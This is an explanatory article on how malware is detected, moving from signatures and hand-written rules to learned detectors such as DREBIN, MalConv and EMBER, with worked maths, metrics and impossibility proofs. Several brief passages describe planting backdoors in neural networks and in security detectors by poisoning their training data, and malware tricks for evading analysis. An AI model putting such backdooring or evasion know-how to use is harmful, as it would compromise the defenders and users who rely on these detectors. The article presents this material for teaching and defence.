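# From hand-written rules to learned rules: what deep learning changes for detecting malicious software

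## Written rules, learned rules and how malicious programs are found

Malicious software, or malware, is software made to harm the computer it runs on or to steal data from its users. Examples include computer viruses, which copy themselves into other programs, and Trojan horses, which appear useful but do harm. Defenders have mostly looked for malware by examining code. A programmer wrote the harmful instructions, so they must be somewhere in the program, and an analyst or an antivirus product can search for them.

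Deep learning changes this search in two ways. A deep learning program's behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has fitted to sample data. Nobody writes these numbers, and in most cases nobody can understand them by reading them. First, defenders can train such a program on samples of malware instead of describing malware by hand. Second, a deep learning program can hold harmful behaviour in its numbers while its code contains nothing harmful.

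### One decision made two ways

Suppose that an app store has to decide whether a phone app is malicious. A programmer can state the decision like this:

```
if the app can send text messages
and the app downloads new code after installation
then flag the app
```

This is a written rule, which consists of a condition and an action that a programmer states in code. Anyone who reads the code can see why the rule flagged an app, and can change a line if the rule is wrong. Some evidence supports the condition about text messages. *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* tested whether the permissions that Android apps request could separate malicious apps from harmless ones, and found permission to send text messages the most promising sign. Harmless messaging apps need the same permission, though, so a rule with that condition alone would flag them all.

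Hand-written rules tend to accumulate exceptions. In their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a rule that marks a review as positive if it contains the word "love", unless "don't" stands before it. They point out that such rules break as the data change, and that features interact in more ways than a person can easily list.

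The other way is to collect apps whose status somebody already knows and fit a rule to them. A logistic classifier is about the simplest program that does this. Describe each app by three yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: x₁, it can send text messages; x₂, it downloads new code after installation; x₃, it uses the camera. The classifier multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds the results, and adds one more number called the bias:

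z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

It then maps z to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The result is the estimated probability that the app is malicious, and the store flags the app if this probability is above 0.5.

All three weights and the bias start at zero, so z is zero for every app and the output is 0.50, meaning that malicious and harmless are equally likely. For a malicious app with features (1, 1, 0), the correct output is 1. Training needs a measure of how far off the classifier is, called the loss. For a logistic classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which here is −ln(0.50), or 0.69. A perfect answer would have a loss of zero.

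The next step is to find out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. For this loss the slope has a simple form, the output minus the correct answer, times the feature:

slope for wᵢ = (output − correct answer) × xᵢ

That gives −0.5 for w₁ and w₂, and zero for w₃, because this app does not use the camera. The bias behaves like a weight on a feature that is always 1, so its slope is also −0.5. Gradient descent subtracts from each number its slope times the learning rate, which the programmer sets. At a learning rate of 1, w₁, w₂ and the bias all go from 0 to 0.5. The same app now has z = 1.5 and an output of 0.82, and the loss has fallen to 0.20.

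The weights the classifier learns depend on the samples it is trained on. If the next sample is a harmless messaging app, with features (1, 0, 0) and a correct output of 0, the classifier wrongly outputs 0.73. A second step of gradient descent then moves w₁ and the bias back down.

| | w₁ (texts) | w₂ (new code) | w₃ (camera) | bias | Output for the malicious app | Output for the harmless app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
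| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the malicious app | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| After the harmless app | −0.23 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The classifier now sorts both samples correctly, but only just. It flags every app that downloads new code, and it counts the ability to send texts slightly in an app's favour. A learned rule, such as this one, is the mapping from input to output that training produces and the weights encode. Nobody chose this rule, which came from training on two samples, and it is a bad one. With many thousands of samples, the weights would probably be more sensible.

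A single weighted sum cannot express every rule, however many samples it is trained on. Suppose an app is suspect if it can send texts but has no message screen, or if it has a message screen but cannot send texts (a fake that collects what people type). An app with both, or with neither, is harmless. Let w₁ be the weight for sending texts, w₂ the weight for the screen, and b the constant added to the sum. To flag the two suspect apps, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero, so their total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be above zero. To pass the two harmless apps, b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be below zero, so the same total must also be below zero, which is impossible for any choice of weights.

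Adding layers solves the problem. One small classifier can respond to texts without a screen and another to a screen without texts, and a final classifier can take both outputs and flag the app if either is high. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic classifiers stacked on top of each other, and deep learning uses networks with many such layers. A person chose what the middle units stand for in this example, but in a real network training determines it, and a middle unit need not match any idea that people have a name for. The loss of a single logistic classifier has one lowest point, which gradient descent finds from any start, but this is not guaranteed with several layers. Because training begins from small random weights, two runs on the same data can end with quite different weights.

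The programmer still writes the architecture (the number of layers and units and how they connect), the objective (the loss that training should reduce) and the code that runs the training. The programmer also chooses the data and their labels. In the phone example, a person picked the three features too, though newer systems often learn the features during training. Training sets the weights, of which there are four in the phone example and millions or billions in a deep network.

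### "Software 2.0"

The best-known statement of this shift is *Software 2.0* (2017), an essay by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who has led Tesla's work on self-driving software. He uses "Software 1.0" to mean explicit instructions that a programmer writes line by line. In Software 2.0, the programmer sets a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples or winning at Go, writes a rough skeleton of the program (the network architecture), and uses computing power to search for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy compared the dataset and the architecture to source code, and training to the compiler that turns source code into a working program. If the network fails on a rare case, the programmer adds more labelled examples of that case instead of editing a line of code.

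He thought this would spread wherever it is easier to collect examples of good behaviour than to write the program, as it already had in image recognition, speech and translation. In a later example, Tesla replaced rules written in C++ with vision networks, according to a summary by Trencseni (2025) in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*. *Software 2.0* also describes two drawbacks. Developers will often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they do not, and a network can fail silently, for instance by adopting an unnoticed bias in its training data.

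A fair objection is that neural networks have replaced much less hand-written code than the essay expected. Trencseni observes that operating system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run on deterministic, hand-written code, though he argues that language models now help to write it. The objection seems right about the forecast, but it doesn't affect the essay's account of how a neural network comes about. It matters for malware detection because most of the software that an attacker might tamper with is still conventional code. That includes code written by a language model, which is also text with conditions that a reviewer can read.

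In a reply to the essay, Boykis (2017) worried instead about trusting systems that people can only observe from outside. She wrote that the best way to understand software is to know how somebody wrote it and to have the source code. Most established ways of finding malware rest on some version of that belief.

### Where analysts look for malicious logic

The oldest tool is the signature, a hand-written pattern that identifies known malware, such as a run of bytes or a checksum of a whole file. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, the first formal account of the subject, gave a toy example. A virus marks each file it infects by putting 1234567 in the first line. A defender replaces the computer's normal run command with one that checks the first line and refuses to start any file with that mark. This defence works until someone changes the mark to 123456. A signature works only if the malicious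 logic sits in bytes that a defender has already seen and new copies keep those bytes. Cohen also sketched a virus that inserts random, useless statements between its necessary ones each time it copies itself, so no two copies need look alike.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what malware tends to do, such as copy itself into other files, overwrite data or hide its presence. The two-condition rule for phone apps is one example. Because a heuristic describes behavior rather than exact bytes, it can catch a new variant of an old virus, but it can also flag a legitimate program that behaves the same way. Heuristics rely on future malware working in roughly the ways analysts have already seen.

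Signatures and heuristics are patterns to compare a program against. An analyst has two main ways to find out what an unfamiliar program does.

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The analyst uses a tool to turn machine code back into instructions that a person can read, then traces what they would do. This assumes that the malicious logic is in the file and that the tool can recover it. Malware authors can undermine these assumptions by adding code that confuses the tool or by having the program download the harmful part later (which is why the phone rule has a condition about new code).

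Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled setting, often a virtual machine that the analyst can reset, and records which files it changes and what else it does to the system. The form of the code matters less here, but the harmful part has to run during the recording. Some malware checks whether it is inside a virtual machine, waits for days, or does nothing until a user clicks something. Cohen's model virus already had a routine that tests a condition, such as the date, and does damage only if the condition holds. Analysts usually combine the two methods, since they can look for odd routines in the code and then try to trigger them in a run.

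In code review, people read a program's source code before anyone builds or releases the program. This method assumes that malicious logic would be visible in the source and that the finished program does what the source specifies. Cohen described a known counterexample to the second assumption, a modified C compiler. (A compiler translates source code into machine code.) When the modified compiler compiles the login program of the Unix operating system, it adds a secret way in for its author. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the same trick to that version. A reviewer could read every line of the login program and of the new compiler and find nothing, because the harmful instructions exist only in the machine code.

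Even so, all of these cases involve harmful instructions somewhere, whether in a file, in memory or in a compiler. The phone classifier's code, by contrast, only multiplies, adds and applies the sigmoid function, and training did not change it. Training could change only four numbers, which determine which apps the store flags. A code reviewer would approve both versions, and someone who traced the program while it ran would see the same multiplications and additions each time. *Software 2.0* lists it as a benefit that a typical neural network alternates between two simple operations and does the same amount of calculation for every input, but this uniformity also leaves an analyst no suspicious branch to find. Anyone who wanted such a program to misbehave on a particular input could put that behaviour into the weights, as demonstrated by the BadNets experiments, described in their own section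 below.

### No program can detect every virus

Even before neural networks, people could not fully check software, as Cohen proved in the 1980s. By his definition, a virus is a program that can change other programs so that they carry a copy of it, which need not be identical to the original. The proof takes only a few lines and already appears, with short pseudo-code, in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984).

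Suppose a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, D finishes and returns "virus" if the program is a virus and "not a virus" if it isn't. We can then write a program C that runs D on C's own code. If D returns "virus", C does nothing and stops. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program.

- If D returns "virus" for C, then C never infects anything, so C is not a virus and D is wrong.
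- If D returns "not a virus", then C infects another program, so C is a virus and D is wrong again.

Either way D makes a mistake on C, so no perfect detector exists. Computer scientists call a problem of this sort undecidable.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) reaches the same result from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this for every program. Evans takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the file system so that P itself can infect nothing, and adds an instruction to infect a file once P has finished. The combined program is a virus exactly when P stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument does not depend much on the definition of a virus, and Rice's theorem extends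 it to any non-trivial question about what a program does.

Cohen's program C defeats one particular detector, but a different detector might classify C correctly. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents his theorem alongside a later, stronger one, which shows that undetectable viruses exist. These viruses change as they spread in such a way that no error-free algorithm can detect them.

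This matters less in practice than it may seem. The theorems concern an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could run a program until it either stops or repeats a state. That is infeasible, because even a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Evans's more useful point is that the proof guarantees only some wrong answer, so a detector can still be right about nearly all the programs that people actually encounter.

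Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about watching behaviour, but their claims are compatible if one separates prediction from intervention. Cohen argued that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable too. His example was a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which counts as a virus under his definition but does so only on certain inputs, so the defender again has to judge by appearance, this time the appearance of the inputs. Evans holds that a monitor which watches a program and blocks harmful actions could in theory be perfect. Such a monitor doesn't need to predict whether a program will ever infect a file, which is undecidable, because it only has to stop the program when it tries. This requires someone to say precisely which actions are harmful, which both Cohen and Evans regard as the hard part. A program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, for example, may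 be malware or an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose.

### How to measure a detector

Cohen himself concluded that, in practice, defenders might accept some false alarms and some misses if they catch a large number of viruses. There are standard measures of how many of each a detector produces.

Recall is the share of malicious items that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Recall and precision sound alike but start from different groups, all the malware in one case and all the alarms in the other. Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 100,000 apps:

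| | 1,000 of the apps are malicious | 100 of the apps are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |
| Accuracy (share of all apps sorted correctly) | 98.9% | 99.0% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but when malware is rarer, eleven out of twelve alarms are false, and the analysts who follow them up would soon stop trusting it. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of malware in the test. Accuracy is a worse measure still, because a detector that never flags anything would score 99.0% in the left-hand column and 99.9% in the right-hand one, beating the real detector both times. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain pie company. A program that labels every tweet "not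 about pie" is 99.99% accurate and has a recall of zero. They recommend precision and recall instead, and often combine the two in a score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the detector above, F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.15 as malware becomes rarer.

Most learned detectors, including the logistic classifier, produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the store flags an app. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. ROC-AUC measures a detector across all thresholds at once. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random malicious item above a random harmless one (a tie counts as half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three malicious apps score 0.9,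 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless apps score 0.6 and 0.2. The malicious app scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a malicious and a harmless app, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

One weakness of ROC-AUC for malware detection is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless files. Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can differ greatly at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what an antivirus product needs.

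All of these figures depend on the samples behind them. Developers normally test a model on labelled samples held back from training, since a model can fit its training samples closely and still do badly on others, a fault called overfitting. Even results on held-back samples can overstate how well a model will do in real use. Giacaglia, in a book chapter also called *Software 2.0*, describes how Makoto Koike, an engineer in Japan, trained a network on 7,000 photographs to sort his parents' cucumbers. It was more than 95% accurate on his test images but about 70% accurate in real use, and Koike suspected overfitting. Malware detectors face a further problem because malware authors change their programs to get past them. The resulting concept drift, which makes a learned rule out of date, is the subject of the TESSERACT study discussed later.

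## DREBIN: a malware detector whose learned rule can be read

Researchers at the University of Göttingen and Siemens released DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, in 2014. It decides much like the phone classifier above, but with about 545,000 yes/no features instead of three. DREBIN has only one layer of weights, so it isn't deep learning, but training sets those weights as it does in a neural network. Each weight belongs to a feature that a person can look up.

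DREBIN's designers wanted to avoid writing rules by hand. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) points out that most static tools for Android relied on patterns crafted by analysts, who often had none for new malware. Ideally, a computer would have worked out Boolean expressions (conditions joined by "and" and "or", like the written rule for phone apps) from the samples. Inferring such expressions from real data is hard, so the researchers fitted weights instead.

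### From an app to a score

DREBIN uses static analysis. It reads the app's manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the app needs, and disassembles the app's code. From these it collects eight sets of text strings. Several of these sets concern API calls, calls to functions that Android provides.

| Source | What DREBIN collects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware the app asks for | GPS |
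| Manifest | Permissions the app requests | SEND_SMS, to send text messages |
| Manifest | Names of the app's components | A service name that several variants of one malware family share |
| Manifest | Events the app listens for | BOOT_COMPLETED, when the phone has restarted |
| Code | API calls that need a permission | sendTextMessage() |
| Code | Permissions the app both requests and uses | SEND_SMS, if the code does send texts |
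| Code | API calls that are common in malware | getDeviceId(), which reads an identifier of the phone |
| Code | Network addresses | Any web address or hostname in the code |

Each distinct string is one feature. An app gets a 1 for every feature it contains and a 0 for all the others, which are the great majority. The score of an app x is then the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

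f(x) = sum of wₛ over all features s in x

DREBIN flags the app if f(x) is above a threshold t. Like the phone example, this rule uses a weighted sum, but the threshold replaces the bias and there is no sigmoid function at the end.

The weights come from a linear support vector machine, which differs from a logistic classifier in what training tries to achieve. Think of each app as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Training looks for a flat boundary that has the malicious apps on one side and the harmless apps on the other, with as wide a gap as possible between the boundary and the nearest apps. Real samples overlap, so the usual form of the method allows some errors at a price. It minimises

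½‖w‖² + C × sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a harmless one, ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights treated as a vector, and the programmer chooses C. A small first term means a wide gap. The second term penalises apps that lie on the wrong side or too close to the boundary. An app well inside its own side adds nothing to it, so the hard cases largely determine where the boundary goes.

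The researchers trained the model on an ordinary computer and sent only the finished weights to the phone, in a file of about 280 kilobytes. Checking an app took about ten seconds on the phones of the time and less than a second on a desktop computer.

### The 2014 test

Between August 2010 and October 2012, the researchers collected 131,611 apps. Most came from Google Play, and the rest from Chinese and Russian app markets, malware forums, security blogs and similar sources. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products, and counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten selected products flagged it. Removing adware left 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps. The researchers trained DREBIN on a random two-thirds of these and tested it on the rest, repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

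DREBIN detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Three earlier research methods, which used only permissions, detected between 10% and 50% at the same false positive rate. The ten antivirus products detected between 4.0% and 96.4%, and only one detected more than DREBIN.

The comparison with antivirus products is less favourable to DREBIN than it looks. DREBIN caught more malware than nine of the ten products, but it raised at least three times as many false alarms as any of them, as their false positive rates ranged from 0% to 0.3% . The products also supplied the labels. Malware that fewer than two of them detected was labelled harmless, so DREBIN's 94% is recall on malware that at least two products already detected. On a subset of older samples, which had been public for longer, six of the ten products beat DREBIN's detection rate of 95.9%.

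A random split also raises DREBIN's score, because variants of one malware family end up in both training and test data. When Arp and colleagues withheld a whole family from training, DREBIN had difficulty detecting it. Adding ten of the family's samples to the training data raised average detection by more than 25 percent, probably because members of a family are often the same app with small changes. A random split also mixes old and new apps, so it hides concept drift (see the section on TESSERACT).

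### Reading the weights

Because the score is a sum, DREBIN can explain a verdict by listing the features that added most to the score. It presents these to the user in ready-made sentences, such as one naming the host an app communicates with. The table below lists the five largest contributions for GoldDream, a Trojan that records text messages and sends data to an outside server. The last column, added here, shows what else could produce the same feature.

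| Feature | Average contribution | Harmless app that might have it |
|---|---|---|
| sendSMS (code that sends texts) | 1.07 | A messaging app |
| lebar.gicp.net (a server) | 0.93 | Probably none |
| DELETE_PACKAGES (permission to remove apps) | 0.58 | An app manager |
| SMS_RECEIVED (reacts to incoming texts) | 0.56 | A messaging app |
| getSubscriberId (reads an identifier of the subscriber) | 0.53 | A phone company's account app |

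This is a good description of GoldDream. An analyst who had never seen the family would learn from it that the app reads and sends texts, removes other apps and contacts a particular server. The second row was learned in training rather than written by hand, but it is close to a signature, since its weight is useful only while the attackers keep that server.

A weight measures how a feature is associated with the "malicious" label in the training samples, given the other features. One of the largest contributions in the paper, 1.26, comes from an event that notifies an app when the battery level changes. Samples of the DroidKungFu family use this event to start a malicious service in the background. A battery monitor would have the same feature and get the same points, because the weight does not measure what the app's programmer intended.

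Overlapping features make this worse. Four of the five largest contributions for FakeInstaller, the most common family in the dataset, come from the ability to send texts: the API call that DREBIN lists as suspicious, the permission, the phone hardware that Android adds to the manifest with the permission, and a restricted API call. Together they add 3.05 to the score. A harmless messaging app would get a similar amount from these features, and the harmless apps that DREBIN wrongly flagged did mostly use text messages and sensitive data. DREBIN also missed some Gappusin samples, because this family mainly downloads other malware and so has few suspicious features.

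*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), co-written by DREBIN's first author, Daniel Arp, reports a more troubling example. It uses apps from two sources, Google Play and a group of other markets. When all the harmless training apps came from one source and all the malicious ones from the other, DREBIN's F1 was 0.899 on test apps collected in the same way. Swapping the sources in the test data reduced F1 to 0.082. The detector had mostly learned to tell which source an app came from. The first score does not show this, and individual weights would only hint at it, since a web address or component name typical of one market looks like any other feature. The 2014 dataset may have the same problem, because some of its samples came from malware forums and blogs, which are unlikely sources of ordinary harmless apps.

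Neural networks also learn such shortcuts, but they have no list of named weights where an analyst could look for them. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) found, on a small dataset, that two deep networks for detecting Windows malware relied on shortcuts too much and on the compiled code, which should matter most, too little.

Because DREBIN relies on correlations, it can miss malware that looks ordinary. In *From Signals to Behaviors*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a fake banking app that silently forwards incoming texts to a remote server. A version of DREBIN they had trained on recent apps classified it as harmless. Reading texts and using the network are each common in harmless apps, and the combination was rare in the training data. Arp and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could lower a malicious app's score by adding features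 typical of harmless apps. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers could also plant a backdoor in a security detector by tampering with its training data. The TrojAI section discusses backdoored versions of DREBIN.

### One malicious app in a thousand

Arp and colleagues considered a false positive rate of 1% acceptable because people install few apps, 41 on the average American smartphone in 2012. Even so, a phone with 41 harmless apps would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴¹ = 0.34), if the errors are independent. For an app store the numbers are much worse. Suppose it holds 1,000,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious:

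| | Malicious apps | Harmless apps |
|---|---|---|
| In the store | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| DREBIN flags | 940 | 9,990 |
| DREBIN passes | 60 | 989,010 |

Precision is 940 ÷ (940 + 9,990), or 8.6%, about the same as in the earlier example with one malicious app in a thousand. In the researchers' dataset, where 4.3% of the apps were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of about 81%. If an analyst needs ten minutes to clear an app, reviewing the store's 9,990 false alarms would take more than 1,600 hours.

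To raise precision to one half without losing recall, the store would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, less than a tenth of the rate in the paper. Raising the threshold t would lower the rate, and *Don't Trust Us* (Massidda, Soi and Giacinto, 2026) shows how much recall is lost at a higher threshold on recent apps. They trained DREBIN on apps from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and tested it on apps from the last quarter of 2025. With a threshold of 0.5, precision was 93% and recall 66%. After they retuned the model and lowered the threshold to −0.215, precision fell to 85% and recall rose to 84%. They preferred the lower threshold because F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

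But 43% of their test apps were malicious. Their figures imply false positive rates of about 3.7% at the higher threshold and 11.7% at the lower one. In the store with one malicious app in a thousand, precision would be 1.7% and 0.7% respectively, and the lower threshold would produce some 80,000 more false alarms. The false positive rates could be lower for ordinary apps, since the harmless test apps came from VirusTotal, and people may upload an app there because it looks odd. The threshold with the best F1 on a balanced test can therefore be a poor choice for a store, which should base its choice on estimates of how much malware it has and how many alarms its analysts can handle.

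Massidda and colleagues also tried using two thresholds at once. The detector passed apps that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one and left those in between, 6.7% of the test set, for dynamic analysis. The design is sensible, but the dynamic analysis did not work well. They submitted 50 malicious and 50 harmless apps from the middle group to a commercial service that runs apps in isolation. With a person operating the apps, the service labelled 40 of the malicious apps and 39 of the harmless ones as malicious or suspicious. Without a person, it detected only 11 of the malicious ones.

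### Allowlists and signatures

A store can also cut false alarms by not applying the learned rule to apps it already has good reason to trust or block. An allowlist names apps that somebody has checked and cleared. If the store's allowlist covered 90% of its harmless apps, and false alarms were spread evenly among them, the 9,990 false alarms would fall to 999 and precision would rise to 48%. Each entry should identify an exact version of an app, for instance by its checksum, because an allowlist of developers' names would also pass a malicious update from a trusted developer.

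Signatures miss new malware, but the antivirus products in the 2014 test had few false alarms and did best on older samples, so it makes sense to run them first. However, this lowers the learned rule's precision. If signatures remove 900 of the store's 1,000 malicious apps, DREBIN has only 100 left to find among the same 999,000 harmless ones. At the same recall, it would flag 94 malicious and 9,990 harmless apps, and its precision would drop to 0.9%. Adding the allowlist would bring precision back to 8.6%.

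Recall on the remaining 100 would probably be lower than 94%, since malware without a signature is more likely to belong to a new family. The learned rule is still useful because it can catch malware that signatures miss. But with such low precision, its alarms are better used to prioritize apps for an analyst than to block them automatically.

Signatures and allowlists are also easier to correct. After an analyst confirms a mistake, a new entry fixes it for that app without changing other verdicts. An analyst could edit one of DREBIN's weights by hand, but that would change the score of every app with that feature.

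### The dataset and the detector in 2025 and 2026

The malware in the 2014 dataset is now at least fourteen years old, but researchers still use it. It was the most common benchmark in the survey *Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis* (2025), with 39 papers, though the survey also lists outdated samples among the field's persistent problems. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) repeats a warning that the dataset may contain duplicate files. Duplicates would inflate results, because a random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 19% of the malware family names change when antivirus products rescan the samples. This affects studies that sort malware into families more than those that only separate malicious apps from harmless ones. A high score on this dataset is now weak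 evidence that a detector would work on current apps.

DREBIN's way of describing an app has lasted better than its samples. According to *More Is Never Less* (2026), linear, tree-based and neural detectors all use DREBIN's features. The list of features keeps growing, and a recent benchmark used in *DeepTrust* (2025) has 1,461,078. Using a neural network with these features does not necessarily improve detection much. When Chow and colleagues trained and tested on Google Play apps alone, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.776, and a neural network with the same features had 0.788. That is a small gain for giving up weights that people can read. However, a detector that used a different description of the apps reached 0.841.

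Song and colleagues retrained DREBIN on 30,000 apps from 2021 to 2023. Its F1 score was 97.8% on other apps from those years and 82.6% on apps from 2024 to 2026, the best result among the six existing detectors they tested. But it wrongly flagged 65.2% of 270 harmless apps that each request at least nine sensitive permissions, such as backup and security tools. These apps are extreme cases, but people may badly need them, so an allowlist should probably start with them.

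Their own system, PRAXIS, aims at a different kind of explanation. A language model suggests harmful things an app might do, and program analysis then looks for connected code that does them. The language model then judges whether the user would know about the behaviour and whether it fits the app's purpose. PRAXIS wrongly flagged 13.0% of the apps with many permissions. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary harmless apps from 2024 to 2026, the same rate as DREBIN, so it would still produce tens of thousands of false alarms in the store with a million apps.

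Explanations of this sort come closer to what an analyst wants to know. A weight can show that an app reads texts, whereas PRAXIS can identify the code that receives a text and the code that sends it away. *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) uses a neural network to mark the parts of the code that seem malicious. But these explanations can themselves be wrong. DREBIN's list of weights shows exactly how it calculated its verdict, even when the verdict is mistaken, whereas somebody has to check whether a language model's account of an app is correct.

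The checks so far have had mixed results. Song and colleagues compared PRAXIS's reports on 81 malicious apps with behaviours that human annotators had listed. The annotators had listed 94.8% of the behaviours PRAXIS reported, and PRAXIS found 80.9% of those on their list. Both figures exclude malware that PRAXIS failed to flag. For *TraceRAG* (2025), specialists from Google's Android security team reviewed reports that a language model had written about flagged apps. In 56% of 25 responses about confirmed malware, they said the report had identified the right malicious functions. They said it had missed important ones in 16% and were unsure in 28%.

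## MalConv and EMBER: learning to detect malware from raw bytes

DREBIN learned its weights through training, but people chose which strings to collect from each app. MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs, takes the raw bytes of a file as input and learns which features to use. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) explained that they took this approach because experts need a lot of time to design features and keep them up to date as malware changes, and because malware often breaks the rules of its own file format, which makes features hard to extract.

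A drawback of MalConv is that, unlike with DREBIN, nobody can look up what a weight refers to. It has still become a standard network for malware detection research, and the backdoor tests in the TrojAI section also use it.

### From two million bytes to one score

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers, which tell Windows how to load the program. The sections after the headers hold code, data and resources such as icons.

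Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, but its meaning depends on where it is. The value 77 can be the letter M, part of an instruction or a dot in an icon. MalConv therefore uses a table to replace each byte with eight numbers, called an embedding, which are set during training. Using the byte values directly would treat 77 as almost the same as 78 and very different from 200, but instructions with close values aren't necessarily similar.

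MalConv reads at most about two million bytes. It cuts off anything beyond that and fills up shorter files with a special value that means "no byte". For a file of 2,000,000 bytes, the sizes are as follows (leaving out the filling):

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 2,000,000 × 8 = 16,000,000 numbers |
| Division into windows of 500 bytes | 4,000 windows, each with 500 × 8 = 4,000 numbers |
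| Gated convolution with 128 filters | 4,000 × 128 = 512,000 responses |
| Global max pooling | 128 numbers, one per filter |
| Final layers | 1 score |

A filter is a weighted sum, like the one in the phone classifier, over the 4,000 numbers in a window. Convolution means applying the same filter to every window. Each filter also has a gate, a second weighted sum of the same size, which controls how much of the first one gets through:

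response = a × σ(g)

Here a is the filter's sum, g is the gate's sum and σ is the sigmoid function. If a is 3, the response is 2.95 when g is 4 and 0.05 when g is −4.

Global max pooling then keeps only the largest of each filter's 4,000 responses. Raff and colleagues also tried averaging the responses, which worked less well. Many informative features occur only once in a file, and averaging dilutes them. A filter that responds with 8 in one window and 0 in all the others has a maximum of 8 but an average of 0.002.

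Pooling has another advantage. The parts of a PE file can appear in almost any order without any change in what the program does, and a maximum is the same wherever it occurs. (Strictly, this holds only when a part moves by a multiple of 500 bytes, since the windows do not overlap.)

But pooling discards where a pattern was, how often it occurred and what stood next to it. The 128 remaining numbers come from at most 128 of the 4,000 windows, so at least 96.8% of the file contributes nothing to the score. Suppose one filter responds to code that reads saved passwords and another to code that sends data over the internet. The final layers can detect that both are present, but not whether the program sends the passwords or something harmless. PRAXIS, described in the previous section, looks for this kind of connection.

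MalConv is a shallow network by deep-learning standards. Raff and colleagues tried up to 13 layers of convolution, but performance got worse, and the intermediate results for two million bytes used too much memory. They also tried training on separate chunks of each file. Accuracy reached 95% on some data but often fell to between 65% and 80% on new files, probably because most of a malicious file is ordinary code, so labelling every chunk "malicious" teaches the network to memorise chunks that have nothing to do with the harm.

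They trained the final version on 400,000 files from an antivirus company and tested it on 77,349 others from the same company. A second test used 65,821 files from public sources, with the harmless ones taken from a fresh copy of Windows and some common applications. ROC-AUC was 0.958 on the company's files and 0.985 on the public ones. Training on two million files raised ROC-AUC on the company's files to 0.982 and left it about the same on the public ones, at 0.981.

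The corresponding accuracies, with malicious and harmless files weighted equally, were 90.9% and 94.0%. None of these figures measures recall at a low false positive rate.

### EMBER: experts design the features

Anderson and Roth (2018) measured that recall in *EMBER* and compared MalConv with a detector that uses designed features. The EMBER dataset covers 1.1 million Windows files, with 900,000 for training (300,000 malicious, 300,000 harmless and 300,000 unlabeled) and 200,000 for testing, half of them malicious. The test files first appeared in the last two months of 2017, after the training files. Copyright prevents researchers from sharing most harmless programs, so the dataset contains a description of each file and an identifying checksum, but not the file itself.

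The description has eight groups of features:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| General information | File size, number of imported functions, whether the file has a signature |
| Headers | Type of machine, time stamp, version of the tools that built the file |
| Imports | Functions that the program takes from Windows and other libraries |
| Exports | Functions that the file offers to other programs |
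| Sections | Name, size and entropy of each section |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 byte values occurs |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in stretches of high or low entropy |
| Strings | Number and average length of readable strings, number of web addresses |

Entropy measures how random the bytes look. If p is the share of each byte value, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when all the bytes are the same and 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Compression and encryption bring it close to 8.

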